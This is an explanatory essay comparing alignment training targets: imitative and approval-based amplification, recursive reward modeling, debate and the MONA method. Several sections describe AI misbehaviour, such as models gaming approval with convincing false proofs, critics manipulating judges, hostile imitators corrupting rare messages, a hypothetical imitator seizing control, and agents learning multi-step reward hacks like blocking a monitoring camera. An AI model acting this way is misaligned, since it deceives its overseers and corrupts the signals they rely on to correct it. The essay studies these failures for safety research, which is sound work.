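A large β keeps M close to the imitator, and a small β lets the scores dominate. The table applies the formula to the near-perfect imitator. Its last row uses a method from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes the concentration on a single answer to maximizing the average score. A KL penalty only limits that tendency. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the scores.

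| Training target | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Approval with penalty, β = 0.1 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Approval with penalty, β = 0.04 | 28% | 2% | 70% |
| Approval alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Probability proportional to score | 32% | 27% | 41% |

Approval training has a different target from the reverse-KL imitation that many developers now use, though the two are easy to confuse because both can use reinforcement learning and both can narrow M's answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL toward a target that contains only the highest-scoring answer. Reverse-KL imitation instead trains M toward the overseer's own mix of A and B, and its penalty for C is unlimited because the overseer never writes C.

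The example doesn't specify whether C is a valid proof. If it is, M has learned something from approval that it could not have learned from imitation. If C contains a subtle error that the overseer misses, M has learned to write a convincing false proof. This kind of approval gaming already happens. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model on mathematics problems using another language model's approval. The approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

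### What the loop converges to

Imitation leads to HCH because, in every round, one can cross out the model and write in the person it imitates. Unrolling the rounds of approval training, from the first model M₁ onward, leads somewhere else:

1. M₁ gives the answer that H, working alone, would rate highest.
2. M₂ gives the answer that H would rate highest after consulting M₁.
3. M₃ gives the answer that H would rate highest after consulting M₂, and so on.

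Under approval training, M₁ gives whichever answer H likes best among all those it could give, including ones H would never have thought of. M₁ can't be crossed out, because this is not the answer H would give. Hubinger describes the limit as a tree in which people alternate with models, with the newest model at the top. Below it is H, who rates its answers, then the older models that H consults, then the people whose approval those models maximize, and so on.

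In the Danish example, the newest M proposes 460,000 and H asks an older model how long pineapples stay in storage. In HCH, the reply would be what a person in that position would say, whereas in the approval tree the older model replies "two weeks" because no other reply would have received a higher score from H and a still older model. H's rating of the 460,000 depends on that reply, so scores at the top of the tree depend on which replies earned approval lower down.

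Approval-based amplification puts a maximizing model at every other level, so its limit is more complicated than M giving whichever answer HCH would rate highest. To produce that simpler limit, developers would first train an imitator of HCH, then freeze it and train a new model to maximize its approval. The result would have one maximizing model at the top and only people underneath.

The people in the approval tree also don't fully determine its answers. If two answers tie for the highest score, any mix of them scores equally well. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for problems where every correct solution earns the same reward, and shows that always giving one particular solution is among the best policies. Other features of training, such as M's starting point, then determine which answer M gives, and that answer influences H's ratings one level up. Predicting what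 HCH would do requires understanding people working together, and predicting the approval tree also requires knowing which of all possible answers those people would like best.

### Scoring by distance

Approval can be set up so that it leads back to HCH. H works out an answer with M's help before seeing M's proposal, then rates the proposal by how close it is to that answer. M gets the highest rating by giving H's answer, so M₁ answers like H, M₂ answers like H with help from M₁, and the models drop out of the tree as they do under imitation.

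This works exactly only if H would always give the same answer. In the example of the three proofs, suppose H gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A scores 0.6 on average, B 0.4 and C 0, so M would always write A, although the overseer writes B 40% of the time. When the answer is a number, M may learn to give one that H would never give. If H would estimate 400,000 pineapples 60% of the time and 600,000 otherwise, and the penalty is the square of the error, M does best by answering 480,000. To reproduce the overseer's mix of answers, H would have to score the probabilities that M gives to different answers, as the imitation loss does.

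Hubinger also doubts the method because it could still reward M for persuading H. H sees M's answer before giving the rating, and the answer could change how H thinks about the rating. A persuasive argument for 5 million pineapples might convince H that the original estimate was careless and that 5 million is close to what H really meant.

Separating the two jobs might help. Arbital describes a version of meeting halfway for everyday use, in which the system occasionally pauses before acting and asks Hugh what he would do. Hugh isn't shown Arthur's choice, so it can't influence his. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is whose, so the method depends on her ability to tell them apart.

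Distance scoring also loses the main advantage of approval. Proof C scores nothing however good it is, and the slow robot loses points for being slow. H can still judge closeness by meaning and accept an answer that makes the same point in different words.

### The 2019 dispute

Saunders began with a puzzle about Atari games. Imitative amplification could train a system to judge how good each move is, and reinforcement learning could then train a player to choose the moves this system rates highest. But improving the player doesn't obviously improve the judge, so the improvement seems to stop after one round.

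He then claimed that, given unlimited computation, imitation and approval perform tasks in much the same way, and that approval doesn't widen the range of tasks. To show this he wrote down an update for each. The approval update is the REINFORCE formula above. The update he called imitation works like this:

1. Take M's current answer as the best so far.
2. Sample another possible answer and ask Amp(M) how good it is.
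3. If it scores higher than the best so far, keep it instead.
4. After many samples, train M to give the winner.

With enough samples and perfect training, both updates lead to the answer that Amp(M) rates highest. In the example, both lead to proof C.

Wei Dai and Shah objected that neither of these is imitation. Wei Dai pointed out that the overseer might deliberately search through only a few answers because a wider search seemed unsafe. A faithful imitator should reproduce that restraint, but the supposed imitation update removes it. Shah observed that if one replaces Amp(M)'s rating with any other reward, the procedure becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that combines random search with gradient updates. For real imitation, he suggested asking Amp(M) the question itself many times and training M on its answers, which leads to 60% A and 40% B.

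Saunders replied that he had in mind an imitated person, H, who is allowed to do anything, including searching all possible answers for the one that scores highest. Imitation allows this by default. The developers could tell H to make only limited searches, but he thought this restriction might be hard to impose without making the system less capable, and someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

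Shah and Wei Dai were right about the two updates. The reply is also right, but it supports a weaker claim than the essay made. It shows only that imitation can lead to the same answers as approval if the overseer, H, chooses to search. The training target is still imitation. In the example, an H who searched through all possible proofs would write C instead of writing A 60% of the time, and M would copy it.

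No one with limited computation can search every possible answer. In one of Saunders's examples, the answers are under 100 characters long, and 26 letters and a space make about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. But H can get far with a small search. Suppose H asks the near-perfect imitator for 100 proofs, rates them all and writes down the best. Each proof has a 1% chance of being C, so H has a 63% chance of finding it. An M that perfectly imitates this H will write C 63% of the time. In the next round H is almost certain to find C among 100 proofs, and after that M will nearly always write it. This is imitation by Shah's definition, and after two rounds it gives the same answer as approval.

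Whether the two targets produce similar behavior depends on what H does. Imitation behaves like approval if H searches for the highest-rated answer, and approval behaves much like imitation if H rates answers by their distance from H's own. Experiments have not settled how often the difference matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that had been proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

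Some of the disagreement was about what "imitation learning" means. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that the term usually makes him think of methods that infer a reward from the expert's behavior and then maximize it, or that train M to fool a classifier. Shah had been using it mainly for training directly on recorded answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore be used for either imitation or approval, depending on whether the reward measures how closely M's behavior resembles the overseer's or what the overseer thinks of that behavior.

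Saunders answered the Atari puzzle by combining approval and imitation in one system. M could use approval to learn to choose moves, and could learn to judge moves by imitating an amplified overseer. The overseer would judge a move by asking what is most useful to know about its consequences, and M could use approval to learn to answer that question. Better answers would improve the judgments, which would improve the choice of moves. Saunders noted that a system trained this way could learn to divide problems better than the people who first demonstrated how, but that a long series of such updates could also take its behavior far from theirs.

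## What do recursive reward modeling and debate change?

In recursive reward modeling, the amplified overseer judges outcomes, and the next model learns to maximize a reward that predicts those judgments. The method extends ordinary reward modeling, which developers use to teach language models to follow instructions. In ordinary reward modeling, a person scores or compares some of an AI's attempts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's judgments. The AI then learns, through reinforcement learning, to get high predicted scores.

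This only works if the person can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Leike and colleagues proposed the recursive version for outcomes that people can't judge alone, such as machine code, a corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. It goes like this:

1. H judges attempts at an easy task without help. The developers fit a reward model to these judgments and train M₁ to maximize its score.
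2. M₁ helps H judge attempts at a harder task. The developers fit a reward model to the assisted judgments and train M₂ to maximize that.
3. In general, Mₖ₋₁ helps H judge Mₖ, a reward model learns to predict what H concludes, and Mₖ trains to maximize the predicted reward.

### Judging a fantasy novel

Suppose M₂ has to learn to write a fantasy novel. Without help, H would have to read a whole book to make one judgment, and M₂ may need thousands of attempts. M₁ can summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. H reads these reports and parts of the text, then decides which of two drafts is better. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score drafts H has never seen.

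M₁ learned its jobs through reward modeling. Leike and colleagues note that most educated people could do these jobs, since each covers one aspect of the book and requires much less text than a novel. The recursion requires the assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. H must also divide the evaluation exhaustively, since M₂ may neglect any quality that nobody checks.

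If M₁'s summary leaves out a hole in the plot, H may prefer the draft that contains it, and M₂ will not learn to avoid plot holes. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes grow from one round to the next. They suggest training some agents specifically to look for them.

### Two differences from approval-based amplification

In recursive reward modeling, Amp(M) trains a reward model that rates M's answers, whereas in the basic form of approval-based amplification, Amp(M) rates each answer directly. The difference is smaller in practice, because approval training would also need a model that predicts H's ratings.

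Keeping the reward model separate from M lets developers test it on its own. Leike and colleagues describe tests on nine Atari games in which the learned reward tracked the true score well in some, such as Beamrider, and badly in others, such as Breakout. The drawback is that M can exploit the reward model's errors. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues therefore want H to keep judging new attempts while Mₖ trains.

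Rewards can also cover many steps. Suppose M writes its novel chapter by chapter, and H rates each chapter. Planting a clue in chapter 3 slows the story and lowers that chapter's rating from 0.7 to 0.6, but it makes a twist in chapter 28 work and raises chapter 28's rating from 0.6 to 0.9. If M trains to maximize each chapter's rating separately, it will leave the clue out unless H foresees the twist and rates chapter 3 higher for including the clue. If M trains to maximize the total, it will include the clue, because the two ratings add up to 1.5 with the clue and 1.3 without it.

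Credit assignment means working out which actions led to a success. H does this in approval-based amplification, while in recursive reward modeling M does it and H only has to recognize a good result. The difference matters mainly when M acts in steps that have consequences along the way, since approval training could also reward a whole novel if the novel counted as a single answer.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) distinguishes narrow reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for how reasonable each choice seems, from broad reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the eventual consequences. Broad methods can discover strategies that no person would think of, but a small error in the reward can do more damage. Recursive reward modeling allows broad methods, while Cotra's version of the loop uses only narrow ones to train each new model.

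Hubinger again works out the limit of perfect training by unrolling the rounds, as he does for approval. The result is also a tree in which people alternate with models, but each model maximizes a reward learned from the person it answers to. The tree is hard to describe further because nobody knows exactly what even one round of reward modeling would converge to.

### How debate differs from amplification

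In debate, two copies of M argue for different answers and H picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. H doesn't need to know how to find the right answer, and the hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

Suppose two copies of M, Alice and Bob, debate how many pineapples Denmark contains. Alice says 460,000, and Bob says 6 million. H asks how long pineapples stay in storage. Alice says two weeks, and Bob says six months, because most of them are in tins. Bob's reply earns a reward only if H ends up choosing 6 million, so Bob benefits from saying whatever helps his case. In approval-based amplification, H would instead ask a copy of M that wasn't defending either figure, and training would reward the reply for how well it answered the storage question alone.

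An opponent can help find errors. If every question leads to three subquestions, there are 243 questions five levels down, and amplification may never train on the one that M gets wrong. A debate can follow a single path of five questions, and Alice has a reason to steer it toward the weak point in Bob's case. But she may not be able to find that point if Bob's argument is long and the flaw could be anywhere. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

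Researchers disagree about whether debate is a form of iterated amplification. Richard Ngo counts it as one type, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). Barnes, in the AXRP interview, calls the two closely related and explains both through an implicit tree of questions like the one in HCH. Christiano doesn't think debate obviously fits the pattern of amplification followed by distillation. But he and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Dario Amodei, expected either both methods to work or neither, so the disagreement is mostly about how to define iterated amplification.

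Perfect training leads to the best possible play. Hubinger points out that the first debater would then defend whichever answer was most likely to win with H as judge, which is the true answer only if the truth is easiest to defend.

### Mixed designs

Developers could add a reward to imitation. M would train to match Amp(M)'s answers and also to help Amp(M) do well at some other task, such as a game. H would play with M's advice, and M would be rewarded according to H's score:

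combined loss = imitation loss − λ · reward

λ sets the weight of the reward. If λ shrinks to zero during training, the limit is HCH. If the imitation loss fades instead, the limit is the strategy that gets the most reward in the game. If neither fades, M converges to a compromise between the two. Hubinger also suggests training M to maximize the reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH.

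The reward could teach M skills that are slow to learn by imitation. But if λ shrinks to zero, M will keep those skills only if HCH would behave the same way. The problem of the robot that copies by failing may also return, because nothing rewards a slow, successful stack once the reward has faded.

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger uses debate as the extra task. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), and after each argument Amp(M) decides whether the debate should continue. If Amp(M) always stops the debate after one argument, the design is the same as imitative amplification.

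Rohin Shah objected that the case for debate assumes players who play to win, whereas here M only advises a human, who chooses the move. Suppose H plays rock-paper-scissors on M's advice but plays rock a third of the time when M recommends paper. To make H's three moves equally likely, M has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. Imitation would instead train M to copy the moves H plays. Hubinger replied that he wasn't very worried, because he mostly wanted training to end at amplification. His reply addresses the limit of training, but it doesn't show that the debates would be useful before then.

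A model trained to imitate HCH could also judge a new model. If the new model learns to maximize the imitator's approval, then in the limit it gives whatever answer HCH would rate highest. If two copies of the new model learn to debate in front of the imitator, then in the limit they debate as well as possible with HCH as the judge. Both limits assume a perfect imitator, but a real one would make mistakes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this.

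Inverse reinforcement learning could also serve as the distillation step. M would use Amp(M)'s answers to infer Amp(M)'s goal, then train to achieve it. This would let the block-stacking robot succeed, though slowly. Cotra's post lists a narrow form of this method, in which M infers H's short-term aims but not H's deepest values.

The limit becomes a tree of people and models that maximize inferred rewards, rather than HCH, because M may pursue the inferred goal in ways that H never would. Behavior alone doesn't determine those rewards. Leike and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since every action is then equally good. The limit therefore also depends on what the developers assume about how H's behavior reflects H's goals.

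### Model-assisted judging in 2025 and 2026

Several parts of recursive reward modeling are now in use, mostly under other names. A traditional reward model gives only a number. According to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has shifted toward generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict.

Many of these models use rubrics, which divide an overall judgment into explicit criteria. For a novel, a rubric might include whether the ending resolves the main conflict and whether the characters behave consistently. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reported in February that people still wrote most of the rubrics in use, but that models were increasingly writing them. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model writes one to five checkable claims about two responses, and the reward model checks these against the responses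 before revising its critique. Writing all this out takes a lot of computation, so *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tries to compress the evaluation into a form that the judge doesn't have to write out.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, came closest to the recursive proposal. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using other models as judges:

1. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to list each proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
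2. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned from them to judge whether the flaws were real. The researchers multiplied the two rewards, so a correct score based on invented flaws could earn nothing.
3. A proof generator trained to maximize the verifier's score.
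4. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to check. The system analyzed each one many times and used meta-verification to confirm any flaws it reported. The resulting labels trained a better verifier for the next round.

Meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so some of the gain could be approval gaming.

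Later systems use similar checks. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a judge of images with a meta-verifier that rewards it for identifying real faults. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does much the same for proofs, and accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. If each check finds a subtle flaw 30% of the time and the checks are independent, at least one of the eight will find it 94% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects 2% of correct proofs, the eight together will reject 15% of them.

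Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a critic as well. One model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker, fixed model voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Training with Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training on the correct answers, and it also kept accuracy from falling later in training.

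Bob's critiques had to be at most 150 words long, because he overwhelmed the judge with longer ones. Even then, he used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. Training against a critic can therefore protect a judge from Alice but still leave it open to manipulation by Bob.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) goes further toward recursion by training one model to divide tasks, solve the subtasks and evaluate the results. The researchers found that each skill needed its own training signal. They also found that choosing rubrics by how widely they spread the scores, a common method, made performance worse because the spread mostly reflected how hard the subtasks were.

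Developers now use models to help judge other models and learn rewards from those judgments. Shao and colleagues also repeat the process with a better judge. Their meta-verifier has an easier task than the verifier it checks, as recursive reward modeling requires.

The assisted human is mostly missing from later work. Leike and colleagues expected H to do a shrinking share of the work but to remain involved at every level, like someone who trains a company's employees, teaches its managers how to evaluate them, and instructs its chief executive. Shao and colleagues used AI to help human graders at first, but in their last two rounds they replaced human labels entirely with automatic ones, which their checks found agreed well with expert judgments. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes recursive reward modeling as removing humans after the first round, which is wrong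 about the original proposal but closer to how Shao and colleagues' system ended up. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results, partly because an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens.

There is also evidence that assistance doesn't reliably make people better at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. For example, suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. An unaided person might judge 72 of those 90 correctly and 5 of the other 10, for 77 in total. With help, the same person might judge 86 of the 90 correctly but only 2 of the 10, for 88. The assisted judgments are more accurate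 on average but worse for training M, which can learn to exploit the errors that H no longer catches. In one of their experiments, raters improved with practice until assistance no longer helped them.

The recursion in the proof system is also shallow. The meta-verifier has no assistant of its own, each reward covers one proof and its self-assessment, and experts can still check the results. The system's success is good evidence that models can help train better judges, but weak evidence about whether the approach would work over many rounds on tasks that nobody can check.

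### The training targets compared

The limits in this table assume perfect training, and the last three rows are the mixed designs.

| Variant | What the overseer supplies | What M is trained on | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Answers | Matching the answers | HCH |
| Approval-based amplification | Ratings of M's answers | Maximizing the rating of each answer | A tree of people alternating with models that maximize their approval |
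| Recursive reward modeling | Assisted judgments of outcomes | Maximizing a reward model's score, possibly over many steps | A tree of people alternating with models that maximize learned rewards |
| Debate | A choice of winner | Winning against a copy of itself | The best possible play in front of the judge |
| Imitation with an added reward | Answers, and a score in some other task | Matching the answers and raising the score | HCH if the reward fades, or the highest-scoring strategy if imitation fades |
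| HCH imitator as judge | Answers, which train the judge | Maximizing the judge's approval, or winning debates before it | A model that maximizes HCH's approval, or the best possible play before HCH |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Answers, as evidence of a goal | Maximizing the inferred reward | A tree of people alternating with models that maximize inferred rewards |

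## Which training target is safer if it is fully met?

Using the limits in that table, we can compare the targets without knowing how well training works in practice. Hubinger divides the safety question into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that really pursued the training target. Inner alignment is about whether training would produce such a model, rather than one that scores well while pursuing something else.

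Hubinger proposed a test for the first question in 2020. A training target is outer aligned at optimum if every model that meets it perfectly is trying to do what we want. If L(M) is the loss of model M and L* is the lowest loss that any model can reach, then every M with L(M) = L* must be aligned. An aligned model can still make honest mistakes. For example, a tree of people will sometimes get a sum wrong. But the target fails the test if even one model with a perfect score is not aligned.

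The test may be impossible to pass if taken literally. Any perfect model could be modified to hack the computer it runs on before giving the same answers, and it would still be optimal because its loss wouldn't change. Hubinger would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output, which makes the hack a wrong output. This definition doesn't cover harm that stays inside the model, such as a simulation of suffering minds, but it is good enough for comparing imitation with approval.

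Hubinger argues that the optimum matters, even though no real training reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. User satisfaction, for example, stops being a good measure once an AI can manipulate users. If we know that a model with a perfect score would be aligned, the score can't diverge from what we want at the top of the scale, though it can still diverge at lower scores.

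### The case for imitation

Hubinger argues that imitative amplification has a strong claim to pass this test:

1. The optimum of imitation is known. It is HCH.
2. HCH consists only of people.
3. Developers can choose those people and tell them what not to do.
4. HCH is therefore probably trying to do what we want.

The argument doesn't apply to approval, because the approval tree also contains models that maximize people's approval, and instructions to the people don't constrain those models. Hubinger also expects the models to gain approval in ways unrelated to giving good answers.

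This shows only that approval is not guaranteed to be safe, not that it is unsafe. Saunders thought that approval could also be outer aligned, but said he still needed to give a fuller argument for why it wouldn't fail. By then, Christiano and Ought had moved from imitation toward approval, largely because M may be too small to copy a much larger team.

The first premise holds only if H never just passes a question to M and repeats the reply. If H did, many models besides HCH would be optimal for imitation, and some of them might be manipulative.

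### Does a tree of good people behave well?

Governments and companies also consist only of people, and one commenter on Hubinger's argument pointed out that human society often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Suppose somebody asks the tree how a fruit importer can sell more pineapples. One helper lists fifty slogans, another estimates how much each would raise sales, and H picks the top one, which hints that other shops' fruit is unsafe. Everyone did their task honestly, but nobody was assigned to check whether the slogan was true.

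Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a stronger version of this objection in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He considers a tree whose members each work for one day, starting out with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. Together they have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky doubts that they could do this without carrying out by hand the steps of a program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions wouldn't affect the result, because they couldn't tell whether the program was doing good or harm.

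Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, so he wants to start with agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people can carry out harmful optimization without realizing it, and that amplification works only if the team can become more capable without this happening. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether people can divide hard thinking into parts they understand. The second premise depends on the factored cognition hypothesis.

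### What instructions cost

The third premise relies on careful instructions, which Hubinger hopes will ensure that all the optimization in the tree comes from its people and not, for example, from ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. Saunders had described how this could go wrong if a misleading philosophical argument or a threat corrupted one member of the tree, who might then pass it on to others. Even a very small risk per person adds up. If each of the 29,524 people in the ten-level tree independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being corrupted, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be.

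One defense, called a low-bandwidth overseer, is to show each person so little text that no dangerous argument fits. But people who see only a few words at a time may have to follow fixed rules to get anything done. They would then be running a program they don't understand, which is what Yudkowsky feared. Hubinger doubts that such an overseer could do very much and thinks people in the tree need to see more.

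Hubinger's instructions would also have to forbid the search that makes imitation behave like approval. Saunders thought doing this without weakening the system could take much more research. For example, he didn't know how the tree could find better ways to divide problems than people already use without searching for whatever earns the most approval.

Saunders added that developers can restrict approval and debate too. They could use automatic checks to reject any answer outside a class known to be safe, and they could limit debaters to quoting human texts. Even so, he agreed that imitation is probably safer by default for any problem the tree can solve without a search. He wanted to use imitation as far as possible and approval only where necessary.

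Wei Dai objected that if capability doesn't matter, it is trivial to make HCH aligned, because one can tell everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless one also says how capable it has to be. Hubinger accepted the point and revised his claim to say that a tree of actual people given careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned.

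That claim is weaker than the original one, and it doesn't settle whether a useful tree can be safe. Restrictions strict enough to make a tree safe might also make it useless, because it might need the searches that make approval risky.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give a separate argument for the safety of advanced AI systems trained to imitate humans. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would let everyone die if they did, so an AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. This is a good argument about the first rounds of amplification, when M imitates one person or a few. It is weaker for HCH, because nobody has observed the behavior of a tree of a million people who each see a small part of a problem.

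### How fast does safety fade when the copy is imperfect?

Yudkowsky's most important objection concerns models that fall short of the optimum. He thought exact imitation would avoid a basic problem of training on results, which he calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it's much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't add a hidden transmitter, because the programmer wouldn't.

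The safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, but not one that people merely can't tell apart from a human, because that model could do anything people can't detect. The two are easy to confuse in training because both may have a low loss.

He illustrated this with a tree that exchanges a quadrillion messages, a billion of which could corrupt the final result if changed. A hostile model that replaces each of these billion messages with probability one in a million will corrupt about a thousand of them, but its loss on each message will be only about 0.000001 higher than an honest model's. Yudkowsky estimated that comparing the model with real people would take around a million samples, each a full day of one person's thinking, to shift the odds against it by a factor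 of 2.7. Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples for each bad model would be enough.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating an expert exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that would beat the 19th-century master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI that could imitate people well enough for the argument to work would therefore already be powerful, and its developers would need some other reason to trust it by then.

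Christiano agreed with most of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and his plan didn't depend on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to look inside M for signs that it had chosen an action for its harmful effects, and he wanted methods for finding the situations in which M would behave worst. Imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place", but he wanted these mistakes to make M less competent without making it harmful. He said he would be largely convinced his plan was doomed if either kind of check proved impossible.

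Christiano, who proposed the method, didn't base its safety on HCH being aligned. Hubinger also pairs imitation with having Amp(M) inspect M. If the inspection works, it could also protect approval-based amplification, which would reduce the advantage of imitation. If it doesn't work, a safe optimum helps little, because nobody knows how far M is from it.

Yudkowsky's numbers assume that M is looking for chances to do damage, and Cohen and Hutter dispute several accounts of how imitation could produce such a model. In one, which comes from an older argument by Yudkowsky, M must decide what to think about in order to predict people well, and the part of M that makes these decisions might seize control of the world to get more resources for prediction. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have seen its choices affect the calculation of the next prediction. The simplest conclusion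 for it to draw is that they affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to seize control. This makes a hostile imitator less likely, but it doesn't settle how an imitator of a very large team would fail.

The dispute continues. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky told Geoffrey Irving in August 2026 that current human institutions could not align a superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed.

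### Why long training finds the overseer's mistakes

Approval gaming needs only one kind of answer that the overseer wrongly rates highly. Wei Dai explained the mechanism in the comments under Saunders's essay. If training goes on long enough, M will sample an answer that exploits a flaw in Amp(M). Each time M samples it, the update makes that answer more likely, until M gives it most of the time.

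The flaw can be extremely rare. If M hits on an exploit once in a million attempts, then over ten million attempts it has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. Under imitation, M might also produce the exploit by accident, but training wouldn't reinforce it, because the overseer didn't write it.

The first remedy keeps M close to a model trained by imitation, using the KL penalty described earlier, with strength β. Suppose the imitator gives the exploit once in a million answers, and the overseer scores the exploit 1.0 and every other answer 0.7.

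A second remedy is quantilization, in which M picks at random from the top-rated fraction of the answers that the imitator might give, instead of always giving the highest-rated one. If M picks from the top 1%, no answer can be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitator.

| Method | How often M gives the exploit |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Approval with penalty, β = 0.1 | 1 in 50,000 |
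| Approval with penalty, β = 0.04 | 1 in 550 |
| Approval with penalty, β = 0.02 | 77% |
| Quantilization, top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Approval alone | 100% |

The penalty works well until β gets a little too small, and then it fails almost completely. That threshold depends on how rare the exploit is and how badly the overseer misjudges it, and the developers know neither. Quantilization has a firmer limit, but it restricts unusually good answers just as much. A brilliant answer that the imitator gives once in a million attempts also can't become more common than 1 in 10,000.

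Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add that distance from the starting model has no direct connection to danger, since a harmful answer may be close to what the imitator would write and a harmless one far from it. They also note that developers can't easily choose the penalty strength or the quantilization fraction if they can't see when M is exploiting the reward.

Saunders suggested a third remedy, in which the overseer spends more effort on each new answer as the number of answers grows. This would work if the overseer could see through any exploit with some finite amount of computing power. The overseer could also reject many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. Saunders said researchers still had to work out and demonstrate both ideas.

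### Does imitation avoid the problem?

Saunders thought that the overseer's mistakes also cause trouble under imitation, and Christiano gave two reasons for fixing them under either target. First, searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to solve problems, and a competitive AI will need to do this once deployed, however it was trained. Second, amplification already contains optimization, because people optimize when they think and a tree of people does much more of it.

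Wei Dai replied that a search by the overseer is likely to be safer than one by the training process. The overseer knows the question, and can decide how many answers to consider and which kinds to avoid. The training process searches blindly, and its designers have to choose all its precautions in advance and apply them to every question.

Christiano hoped to deal with the mistakes through "security amplification", organizing the copies so that the team is harder to fool than one person. But he noted that this would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. M could still develop new ones in training.

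Christiano is right that imitation still needs a robust overseer. But approval exposes the overseer's mistakes to a search on every question, while imitation does so only when somebody in the tree decides to search. How much safer this makes imitation depends on how often hard problems require such a search.

### Approval one step at a time

Approval has its own safety advantage over rewards that cover many steps. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which is the method that Filan discussed with David Lindner. In MONA, the training signal for each action is:

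immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action for later rewards, so an agent can learn a multi-step reward hack, in which one action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. MONA gives the agent no credit for what it gains later, so training favors the first action only if it looks useful to the overseer, whether or not the overseer spots the hack.

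The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback in each:

- **Programming.** A language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earns a reward for passing the tests. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem.
- **Loan decisions.** A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.
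- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box for another reward.

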